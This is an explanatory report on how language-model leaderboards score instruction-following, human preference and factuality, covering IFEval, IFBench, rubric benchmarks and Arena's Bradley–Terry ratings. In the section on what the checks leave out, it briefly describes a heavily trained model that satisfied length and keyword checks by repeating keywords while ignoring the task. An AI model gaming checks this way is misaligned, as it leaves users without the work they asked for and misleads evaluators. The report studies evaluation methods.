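# How instruction-following, human-preference and factuality evaluations of language models relate

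## The three kinds of evaluation and what each one asks

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which researchers and companies rank in many ways. Three common rankings order models by how reliably they follow explicit instructions, how often people prefer their answers, and how often their statements are true. The rankings partly agree, since a stronger model tends to do better at everything. But a model can lead one ranking and trail in another, which matters to anyone who picks a model from a published ranking and to any developer who trains a model to place higher in one.

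### Models, prompts, benchmarks and judges

The prompt is the text a user gives a model, and the answer is the text the model returns. The model generates its answer one token at a time. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word.

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights inside it, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous collection of text. A pretrained model has absorbed a great deal but does not reliably do what people ask. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, to write a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments and no story, which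 is a reasonable guess at what might come next on a web page full of writing exercises but useless as an answer.

Post-training, the second stage, reshapes this behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main techniques. Developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers and penalizes others. The reward can come from human preferences or, where a task such as mathematics or coding allows it, from an automatic check. So developers decide during post-training which kind of success to reward, and that choice probably affects the rankings.

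A benchmark is a shared set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores. A benchmark score is always a stand-in for the quality evaluators want to measure, which is usually something abstract, such as "mathematical reasoning", that nobody can measure directly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, calls this quality the measurement construct and advises evaluators to define it before they run any tests.

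A short program can grade some answers, for instance by counting sentences, and a person can read an answer and form an opinion. Evaluators increasingly use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades or compares the answers of other models. LLM judges are cheap at scale and apply the same criteria to every model. However, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating grading can shift an evaluation toward what machines score easily instead of what the evaluators actually care about. It recommends checking automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

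### Three questions about one answer

Instruction-following evaluation tests whether an answer meets the explicit requirements of the prompt. Each checkable requirement, such as "use exactly three bullet points", is a constraint. Obeying constraints differs from doing the underlying task well. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) separates the two in small language models by giving each model a familiar task under two instructions. The first matches the usual goal of the task, and the second asks for a well-defined departure from it. A model that can do the task may still fail to follow the second instruction.

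Many authors, though, use "instruction following" to mean the overall quality of an answer to an open-ended request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an evaluation of how well a model follows instructions, in which people compare two answers and pick one. Under the definitions used here, that is a preference evaluation. Readers comparing leaderboards can therefore identify the kind of evaluation from its method, but not reliably from its label.

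A preference evaluation measures which models' answers people like better. It ranks the models using judgments of which of two answers is better. On the best-known platform, Chatbot Arena (renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena), a visitor sees answers from two models side by side and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both bad". A statistical model then converts the votes into a Bradley–Terry rating for each model. An LLM can also judge the answers instead of a person.

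When people are asked to pick the better answer, they have to decide what "better" means, and they can reasonably disagree. *HELM Instruct*, a 2024 Stanford evaluation by Zhang, Mai and colleagues, illustrates this with a prompt about getting the smell out of gym shoes. One answer suggests, in two sentences, washing them or using a deodorizer. The other gives seven detailed tips under headings, including leaving the shoes in the freezer overnight. Some readers will prefer the thorough answer and others the quick one.

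A factuality evaluation tests whether the claims in an answer are true, or whether a given source supports them. A summary can pass the first test and fail the second if it adds a correct fact that isn't in the original document. Researchers call false or unsupported content "hallucination", and they define and count it in several incompatible ways.

Factuality is also narrower than honesty. Ouyang and colleagues point out that measuring honesty requires comparing what a model states with what it "believes", and that nobody can confidently infer those beliefs from its parameters. They instead checked the model's statements against the world. A factuality score therefore doesn't show whether a model has any internal sign that its wrong answers are wrong.

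### One prompt, three answers

This example shows how the three kinds of evaluation differ. Suppose a user types: "Who led the first expedition to reach the South Pole and when did it arrive? Answer in exactly two sentences and use no commas." This is a factual question with two constraints, and three models reply to it.

The *Shackleton answer* reads: "Ernest Shackleton led the first expedition to reach the South Pole. His weary but triumphant party arrived in January 1909." It meets both constraints but is false, because Shackleton turned back that month about 180 kilometers short of the Pole.

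The *curt answer* reads: "Roald Amundsen led it. It arrived on December 14, 1911." Both facts are right. The date contains a comma.

The *long answer* looks like this:

Roald Amundsen led the first expedition to reach the South Pole, arriving in December 1911. He and four companions travelled by ski and dog sled from their base at the Bay of Whales. His rival, Robert Falcon Scott, turned back before the Pole. Two of Amundsen's men died on the way home.

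It follows neither constraint. It answers the question correctly but then adds two false claims. Scott did reach the Pole, in January 1912, and all of Amundsen's party came home safely.

Three graders could evaluate the answers: a program that checks the constraints, a voter who reads quickly without looking anything up, and a fact checker who splits each answer into separate claims and checks every one.

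| | Constraint checker | Typical voter | Fact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackleton answer | 1st (2 of 2 constraints met) | 2nd (clear and confident) | 3rd (0 of 2 claims true) |
| Curt answer | 2nd (1 of 2 met) | 3rd (flat, nothing extra) | 1st (2 of 2 true) |
| Long answer | 3rd (0 of 2 met) | 1st (rich and well laid out) | 2nd (6 of 8 true) |

Each grader has a different winner and a different loser, and none of them has made an error by the standard of the job.

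The voter's column is the least certain. A voter who remembers Amundsen from school would put the Shackleton answer last, and one who cares about the instruction would mark down the long answer for its commas. Real votes tend to favor correct answers, but not consistently. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a set of about 136,000 Arena votes and selected mathematics prompts that had a definite answer and on which two LLM judges agreed about which responses were correct. When one response was right and the other wrong, voters picked the right one 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still chose a winner 56% of the time, so something besides correctness was influencing them. Mathematics is also a fairly easy case, since voters can often check the working on the spot, whereas they would have to look up who reached the South Pole.

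The scores in the other two columns also depend on someone's judgment about how to score, even when the grading is mechanical. If the constraint checker gives credit only when an answer meets every constraint, the curt answer and the long answer both score zero. If the fact checker checks only the claims that address the user's question, the long answer is entirely correct and ties with the curt one.

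### The separate measurements of 2022

Researchers have asked all three questions about the same model since at least InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI announced in January 2022 and Ouyang and colleagues described in a paper that March. OpenAI made InstructGPT by post-training GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the outputs of different models, and OpenAI used this material to fine-tune GPT-3 and then to reward it for the kind of answer the contractors liked.

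On the grading form, a contractor gave each answer an overall quality score from 1 to 7, then marked yes or no for a list of further points, including whether the answer satisfied a constraint in the instruction and whether it contained a hallucination. The contractor then ranked all the answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The same person therefore judged each answer on preference, constraints and made-up content, and the paper reported the three separately.

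Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time (plus or minus 3 points). The figure was 71% when GPT-3 had some worked examples in its prompt. The contractors even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

InstructGPT also met explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3 did. Its performance still dropped when a prompt combined several constraints, as in the paper's example of a request to list ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

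The findings on truth were good overall and uneven underneath. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only what the supplied text contains, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Ouyang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that tempt a model to repeat popular myths (whether coughing can stop a heart attack, say). Here the small model is the interesting one. In the automatically graded version of the test, with a plain question-and-answer prompt, the rates of true answers were:

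| Model | Parameters | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 31.2% |
| InstructGPT | 1.3 billion | 29.7% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 28.4% |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 71.2% |

On TruthfulQA, the small InstructGPT gave slightly fewer true answers than the original GPT-3 of the same size, and about as many as the much larger GPT-3 that it beat on preference. Post-training had made people like the small model's answers much more, with almost no gain in truthfulness on this measure. The small InstructGPT does better if answers must be informative as well as true, scoring 28.5% against 19.3% for the GPT-3 of the same size. TruthfulQA is one narrow test, so this is limited evidence, but it is an early case of preference and truthfulness evaluations ranking models differently within a single paper.

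The preference figures also partly reflected truthfulness. During training, OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them instead that, for most tasks, being truthful and harmless mattered more than being helpful. A contractor who followed those instructions and recognized the Shackleton answer as false would have marked it down. Visitors to Arena get no such instructions, so "people preferred it" can refer to two different measurements.

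Separate leaderboards for the three questions developed later. Arena's votes became the standard ranking by preference, while constraint and factuality tests got their own benchmarks. Specialization made each measurement larger and more precise, but it also removed the link that the 2022 grading form had provided between them. A model's three scores now usually come from different prompts and different graders, so the same answer is rarely graded on all three.

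One remaining question is how closely the rankings agree when they cover the same models. Researchers usually measure this with a rank correlation, which runs from -1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). If the correlation were high, a buyer could look at one ranking and skip the rest.

The other is the information lost when a leaderboard combines several results into one aggregate score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the uneven performance of current systems makes them difficult to assess with a single metric. In the South Pole example, each answer's three placings average exactly 2, so a combined table would show a three-way tie between a confident falsehood, a correct answer with a stray comma, and a well-presented page of mostly accurate history that the user had asked not to receive.

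## How instruction-following is scored

A program could grade both constraints in the South Pole example by counting sentences and searching for commas. IFEval, the benchmark that set the pattern for this kind of scoring, consists entirely of such checks. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* because human graders were slow and expensive, and LLM judges could be biased or wrong. Later benchmarks have used harder constraints or returned to LLM judges, but they mostly keep IFEval's way of counting results.

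### IFEval and its four scores

Zhou and colleagues chose 25 types of constraint that a short program can verify, including a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a ban on commas, and an exact closing phrase. They built each prompt by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to a basic request such as "write an essay". They used a language model to find combinations that made no sense, and discarded those. They also used it to reword the remaining prompts, so that a model couldn't do well just by recognizing one phrasing. Then they checked and edited every prompt by hand, ending up with 541.

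Each type of constraint has its own checking function, which takes the answer and the details of the constraint (such as the number of words) and returns pass or fail. Strict scoring applies this function to the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which can be harsh. For example, if a prompt asks for an email ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold text make the match fail. Loose scoring therefore also checks edited versions of the answer. The possible edits are removing the asterisks, deleting the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and deleting the last line. The program tries every combination of these edits, including none, which makes eight versions, and the constraint passes if any version passes.

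There are two ways to add up the results. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that the answers meet.

Suppose a prompt asks for an invitation to a street party with at least 30 words, no commas, and the closing phrase "See you there." The model opens with a separate line, "Sure, here is your note:", and continues:

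Our street party starts at noon on Saturday. Please bring a chair and a dish to share. There will be music until six. See you there.

The whole answer has 31 words and the right ending, but it has a comma after "Sure", so it meets two of the three constraints under strict scoring. Under loose scoring, it meets all three because the program removes the comma when it deletes the first line.

| | Prompt-level accuracy | Instruction-level accuracy |
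|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0% (0 of 1 prompts) | 67% (2 of 3 constraints) |
| Loose | 100% (1 of 1) | 100% (3 of 3) |

Loose scoring is too lenient here. Without its first line, the note has only 26 words, so no single version of the answer meets all three constraints. The program tests each constraint separately, so it accepts the word count of the full answer and the lack of commas in the trimmed one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that loose scoring can wrongly pass answers to prompts with word limits, and they present it as a complement to strict scoring.

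An "IFEval score" reported without further details could refer to any of the four metrics, which can give quite different results. In the original tests, GPT-4's scores ranged from 76.9% (strict, prompt-level) to 85.4% (loose, instruction-level). PaLM 2 Small, a weaker Google model, scored 43.1% and 59.1% on the same two metrics.

### New constraints in IFBench

By 2025, IFEval had become easy for the best models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang et al., 2025) reports a score of 95.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5. But a high score on 25 known constraint types might reflect practice on those types more than a general ability to obey constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) argues that this was true of most models. It notes that the developers of Nemotron-4 340B described making training data from IFEval's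 own list of constraints.

Pyatkin and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), built IFBench to test models on constraints they weren't trained on. The benchmark has 58 new constraints, which the researchers wrote or collected from people who use language models. One requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. The researchers added the constraints to requests from real chatbot conversations, and human annotators checked that each pairing made sense.

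Tülu 3 8B, a small open model from Ai2, scored 82.4% on IFEval but only 28.9% on IFBench. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues take the gap between the two benchmarks as evidence of overfitting. Overfitting is probably part of the explanation, but they also deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so the gap isn't a clean measure of overfitting.

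Dong and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They kept IFEval's types of constraint and made ten versions of each prompt by changing the wording, adjusting a number or adding a harmless extra requirement. A model got credit only if it passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3% in relative terms, to about 78%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell by 54.7%. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version would pass all ten only about 66% of the time, so GPT-5's drop is less severe than it sounds. The change in ranking is more informative. Google's Gemma 3 27B was 17th on IFEval and 7th on the stricter test.

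Most published IFBench scores for new models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The original benchmark has 300 prompts, but the company uses a single-turn version with 294, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It runs each prompt five times and reports loose prompt-level accuracy. The top three scores in the table below are the highest on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page in late 2026. The others are Artificial Analysis results that Ai2 (2026) published in May.

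| Model | Developer | IFBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (medium reasoning effort) | xAI | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 82.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Google | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | Google | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 75.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 54.3–58.6% |

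On IFBench, models from the same developer score alike, even when they differ a lot in size and general ability. For example, Google's lightweight, cheap Flash-Lite model scores about the same as its Pro model. This suggests that IFBench scores depend heavily on how each developer post-trains its models.

### Requirements that no program can check

People often ask for things that a program can't verify, such as a friendly tone or an explanation for a beginner. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some of their constraints seem contrived. Evaluators can instead break a request into a list of yes-or-no requirements, called a rubric, and have an LLM judge check each one.

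He, Li and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, built *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark of 1,645 conversations. Human experts wrote all the prompts and rubrics. Some conversations consist of one complicated request. Others run for several turns, and the model has to follow instructions from earlier turns. A third group starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's first message. The researchers kept only prompts on which a model had failed, which makes the test harder than ordinary use.

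In one conversation, the user asks for between five and eight hikes in the Ozarks. The rubric has seven items, which include putting the trail names in bold, italics and underline, ordering the hikes from shortest to longest, and replacing two trails from the previous answer. A human grader found that one answer met six of the seven items, missing one because its headers were only in bold. *AdvancedIF* uses prompt-level accuracy, which is all-or-nothing, so an answer like this scores zero. GPT-5 did best in the paper's tests, with 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 74.7%.

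Grading with rubrics is much closer to what users want from a chatbot, but the grades are less certain. He et al. compared their judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, with human experts on individual rubric items and found an F1 score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *RubricEval* (2026), which tests LLM judges on single rubric items, GPT-4o scored only 56% on the harder items.

The benchmark *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) uses both program-checked constraints and rubrics. One part has 1,245 conversations, each with one to three of IFBench's constraints, which a program checks. The other part has 1,471 tasks with rubrics, and LLM judges check most of the rubric items. The model's final answer has to satisfy every constraint, even if the user stated it many turns earlier.

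On the program-checked half, the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on only 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Memory doesn't seem to be the problem, since models obeyed constraints from the first turn as often as those from the last. The difficulty is meeting several constraints at once, as the average pass rate fell from 33.4% with one constraint to 12.5% with three.

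On the rubric half, models passed between 53.0% and 76.5% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first. The two halves order the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But Claude models tend to do better on requirements about meaning than on those about exact form, so their low IFBench scores don't show that they are poor at following instructions in general. Opus 4.6's first place deserves some caution because the model also wrote the rubric tasks, the researchers kept only tasks it could solve, and it was one of the three judges.

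Xu and colleagues also measured how much the choice of judge matters by having all three judges grade the same answers. A model's pass rate varied by 7.1 points on average depending on the judge, but the order of the models hardly changed. The judges agreed on about 95% of individual items, but about 90% of items pass under any judge, so two judges would often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only moderate. A rubric score is therefore useful for comparing models under the same judge, but not very meaningful on its own.

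### What the checks leave out

Checks like these would give the Shackleton answer full marks, and they can also pass a refusal. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when, and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so "I can't help with that" would pass.

The score also doesn't reflect how narrowly an answer fails. If the limit is 100 words, an accurate and useful answer of 101 words gets the same zero as 500 words of nonsense.

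Rubrics could include items about truth, but He and colleagues told their prompt writers to avoid overlap with factuality to isolate instruction-following. In the hiking example, the judge checks that each hike has a time in the right format and that the times are in order. A model that invented all the times would pass both items if it formatted and sorted them correctly.

A model can even pass checks on length and keywords while ignoring the task itself. Pyatkin and colleagues show an example from a model they had trained heavily on constraints. The prompt was a mathematics problem about the best price for flowers in a shop, with a minimum length and a list of required keywords. The model repeated the keywords in bold, over and over.

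Researchers can easily measure both correctness and instruction-following in programming, since they can run the code. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds checkable instructions about style and structure to programming problems that already had correctness tests. Its simplest example is a request for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers with a "for" loop. A function that gets the right numbers by recursion (calling itself) passes the correctness tests but fails the instruction. Adding five instructions to each problem reduced the number of correct programs by about 6% on average, although none of the instructions concerned what the program should compute. Even the best model followed all five on fewer than half of the problems.

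### Saturation and compressed scores

On June 16, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its aggregate score, the Intelligence Index, saying that IFBench had saturated, meaning it no longer separated the leading models well enough. Five weeks earlier, Ai2 had written that IFBench, unlike most benchmarks in the index, had not saturated.

Both descriptions are partly right. The Claude models were more than 20 points behind the leader in May, which is far too much to be chance. But the top models have similar scores, which is what saturation usually refers to. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable.

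Their test compares the gap between two models with the error that comes from using a limited number of questions. For scores s₁ and s₂ on n questions, the standard error of the gap is approximately

√( s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₂(1 − s₂)/n ).

For two models that each score near 83% on 294 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3.1 percentage points. A gap has to be roughly twice that, or six points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. First and second place in the table differ by 0.4 points, or about one question. By this standard, none of the five models below Grok 4.3 is clearly worse than it.

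These margins are approximate. The true error is probably smaller, because all the models answer the same questions and Artificial Analysis averages five runs. Akhtar and colleagues get much wider margins because they replace n with its square root to keep very large benchmarks from dominating their comparison.

When scores are this close, the order is partly random. The formula implies that a model that is truly one point better than another will still finish behind it about 37% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a true gap of ten points. Small changes in the test can therefore reorder the leaders. In May, Ai2 listed Grok 4.3 second with 81.3%, without naming a reasoning setting, and scoring two points higher at medium effort was enough to put it first. A ranking also doesn't show the size of the gaps. First and second place in the table are 0.4 points apart, while the best Claude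 model is 17 points below GPT-5.5.

Saturation is common in other benchmarks too. Akhtar and colleagues found it to be high or very high in 29 of the 60 they studied. Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to help, but benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. *ComplexIF* has about four times as many program-checked tasks as IFBench, and its best score is still below 50%. It uses nearly all of IFBench's constraints, so for now developers can get a wider spread of scores just by asking models to obey several of them over a longer conversation.

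## How human-preference ratings are computed

In a preference evaluation, each voter decides what makes an answer good, whereas a constraint checker applies a rule written in advance. The rating therefore depends on who votes, what they ask, and the statistical method used to compute it from the votes. Arena publishes most of its method.

### One vote, step by step

Arena has no fixed list of questions, so visitors write their own prompts. Arena sends each prompt to two models and shows the answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting for one answer, a tie or "both bad". Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that voters therefore can't judge a model by its reputation. Votes cast after the reveal don't affect the ranking, according to Arena's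 *FAQ*.

After voting, the visitor can ask a follow-up question, which goes to a new pair of anonymous models. Both receive the winning answer as part of the conversation. About 70% of votes in mid-2025 were the first in their conversation, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. The other 30% partly depend on how well a model continues from text another model wrote. Google's Gemini models did noticeably worse in these later votes.

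Arena chooses which models to compare. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), all public models typically have an equal chance of being chosen, except that new and leading models appear more often. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. Companies can also test unreleased models under code names.

Since May 2026, some votes have come from people who didn't ask for a comparison. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that the site turns 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models. These chats tend to have longer, harder prompts, more coding and more explicit instructions, so the change also altered the mix of requests behind the ratings.

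### Who votes, and on what

Arena's voters are volunteers. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that they chose both to use Arena and to vote, so they aren't a random sample of chatbot users. Arena describes its community as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no proportions. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which set out the method, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. English accounted for 77% of those conversations, and its share had fallen to slightly more than half by mid-2025.

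The prompts lean towards technical work. In the Arena votes that Jung and colleagues analyzed, about 30% of prompts concerned programming and software development. More than 1,000 were just greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. In another 205, users asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". Arena now discards most copies of very common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.

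The exact number of Arena prompts with a checkable answer is unknown. Jung and colleagues counted them only in mathematics, where 2,773 of 8,035 prompts had a definite answer. Those 2,773 make up about a third of the mathematics prompts and 2% of all the votes in the dataset. The overall share is surely higher than 2%, because many coding requests and factual questions also have checkable answers. Most requests for stories or personal advice don't, and for those the voters' opinions may be the best evidence available.

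*Chatbot Arena* checks the quality of the votes by comparing a sample of them with experts' judgments of the same answers, and reports good agreement between the experts and the crowd.

### From votes to ratings

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model gets one number, and the gap between two numbers predicts how often one model will beat the other:

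P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)),

where the gap is A's rating minus B's. The 400 is a convention borrowed from chess ratings. It means that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one.

If two models' ratings differ by 13 points, the higher-rated model should win about 52% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−13/400)) is about 0.519. The same calculation gives about 54% for a 30-point gap and 64% for a 100-point gap.

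The formula can also convert a win rate into a rating gap. If A wins 60% of its battles with B, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points.

With hundreds of models, the software has to fit all the ratings together. It chooses the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. In the simplest version, where every vote has the same weight, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

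Suppose there are three models, A, B and C, and each pair is compared 100 times. A beats B 60 times, and B beats C 60 times. Each of these results implies a gap of about 70 points, which would put A 141 points above C and predict 69 wins for A over C. But A beat C only 55 times. No three ratings can match all these results, so the fitted ratings put A 35 points above B and B 35 points above C.

| Pairing | Actual wins (of 100) | Predicted wins |
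|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 55 |
| B over C | 60 | 55 |
| A over C | 55 | 60 |

The predicted total of 115 wins for A is correct, but the prediction for each pairing is off by five wins. A Bradley–Terry rating is therefore an average over opponents, and it can be wrong about the two models a buyer is comparing.

Arena originally used Elo, the chess system that updates a player's rating after every game. Elo suits players whose strength changes over time, but its ratings depend on the order of the games. Arena later switched to fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together, which removes the effect of order. It also gives less weight to pairings that occur often, so that its choice of opponents doesn't distort the ratings, and it can add style control, an adjustment for length and formatting.

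Ties and "both bad" votes made up 27.5% of the votes that Jung and colleagues studied. Analysts commonly count a tie as half a win for each model. A "both bad" vote is harder to handle because the rating model only describes how strong models are relative to each other. If every answer on Arena became equally worse, the ratings could stay the same.

The ratings have no natural zero, so a rating of 1,500 is meaningful only in comparison with another rating. LMArena's 2025 analysis fixed an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and measured all the others relative to it.

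### Ten models within 26 points

By November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had collected about 9.2 million votes on 427 models for its main text leaderboard. The last column below shows the formula's results for the top ten models.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Rating | Predicted wins for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1,520 | 51% |
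| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1,512 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1,512 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,507 | 53% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1,504 | 53% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1,503 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1,502 | 54% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1,502 | 54% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1,501 | 54% |

Voters would prefer the tenth model's answer to the leader's almost half the time. Someone choosing a chatbot would find that difference hard to notice, and it could easily matter less than price. The order is also very different from IFBench's, where Claude Opus 4.7 was at least 24 percentage points behind Grok 4.3. Here, Claude Opus 4.7 is tenth and Grok 4.3 isn't in the top 15.

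Measuring the win rate between two models to within one percentage point, enough to tell 51% from 50%, takes about 9,600 direct votes. Arena needs fewer for each pair because it also uses the models' results against shared opponents when fitting the ratings, but some uncertainty remains.

Arena expresses this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval around each rating. If it repeated the whole process many times with new votes from the same kinds of people and prompts, about 95% of the intervals would contain the rating that unlimited votes would produce. In a slightly earlier version of the table, Arena gave the leader 1,526 ± 10 points from 4,273 votes and the runner-up 1,522 ± 5 from 20,779. The runner-up had about five times as many votes and an interval half as wide, roughly as expected, since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of votes.

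Arena also publishes a rank spread, the best and worst ranks a model could have given all the models' intervals. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of the model's interval. The top-ranked model's interval ran from 1,516 to 1,536, and only two other models had intervals extending above 1,516, so its rank spread was 1 to 3. The model in tenth place, rated 1,497 ± 5, had a spread of 4 to 21.

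Rank spreads are conservative because two models count as possibly tied whenever their intervals overlap. The leader had a rating of 1,526 ± 10 and the third-place model had 1,511 ± 6, so their intervals overlapped by one point and Arena's method allowed for a tie. But for the two to be tied, the leader's rating would have to be too high and the other model's too low. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the 15-point difference is √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points, which is small enough to conclude that the leader was ahead.

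The intervals account only for random variation in which votes were collected. They don't account for changes in who visits the site or what people ask, or for the possibility that voters reward the wrong things. They also don't account for new competitors, which can lower a model's rank. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, Claude Fable 5 led the table in early September with 1,507 points. By late November it had lost only three points but was sixth, behind five models that weren't in September's top ten.

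### Category leaderboards

Arena also ranks models by type of request. It labels each prompt, then runs the same fit using only the votes on prompts with a given label. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* explains that simple rules can identify some categories, such as coding, while a language model with a checklist assigns the less obvious ones. A prompt can belong to several categories or none.

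Rankings within a category can differ from the overall ranking. Jung and colleagues grouped prompts by topic and found that the model MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. None of the eight Claude models in their data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for processing and analyzing data. Narrow categories have fewer votes, so their scores have wider confidence intervals. In one such category, Arena gave the leading model 1,564 ± 25 points based on 605 votes.

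The instruction-following category contains prompts with clear, specific requirements. Arena's example is a request for three paragraphs about dogs, each with exactly five adjectives, followed by a bulleted list of three care tips. About 21% of prompts had this label in mid-2025.

The share of prompts placed in the category depends on the labeling model. Many prompts dropped out when LMArena replaced its old labeler with a stricter one. LMArena had compared both labelers with labels from four stronger models. By that measure, 57% of the prompts the old labeler put in the category belonged there, compared with 89% for the new one. But the new labeler missed 30% of the prompts that belonged, while the old one missed 11%.

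This leaderboard measures preference, despite its name. Arena selects prompts that contain instructions and counts which answers people liked, but nobody checks whether the answers followed the instructions. To check the answers about dogs, a voter would have to count the adjectives in six paragraphs, three from each model, and most people probably won't. The South Pole prompt would fit this category well because it sets a two-sentence limit and bans commas, but the long answer could still win the vote.

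Arena's 2024 comparison of its leaderboards supports this reading. The instruction-following ranking was closer to the overall ranking than any other category's was. This could be because following instructions matters in most requests, or because the same voters apply the same tastes whether or not a prompt contains constraints. Separating these explanations requires more than the votes, such as a program that checks whether responses meet the constraints.

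### Replacing voters with an LLM judge

Collecting thousands of votes is too slow for a developer who wants to compare several versions of a model in a day. Researchers therefore built automatic substitutes that run a fixed set of prompts and use an LLM judge to decide which answers are better. The best known are MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, both from 2023, and Arena-Hard, from 2024.

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use the same pipeline:

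1. The tested model answers every prompt in the set.
2. The software pairs each answer with a stored answer to the same prompt from a baseline model, which is the same for everyone.
3. The LLM judge reads the prompt and both answers, and picks the better one.
4. The share of comparisons that the tested model wins is its win rate, and the leaderboard sorts models by it.

MT-Bench usually scores answers without comparing them to a baseline. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it as a series of open-ended questions that test multi-turn conversation, with answers graded by judges such as GPT-4. In its standard form, the judge grades each answer from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average of these grades.

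| | Prompts | Baseline | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | None | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 single requests | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard (first version) | 500 difficult requests from Arena users | GPT-4, March 2023 version | GPT-4 Turbo |

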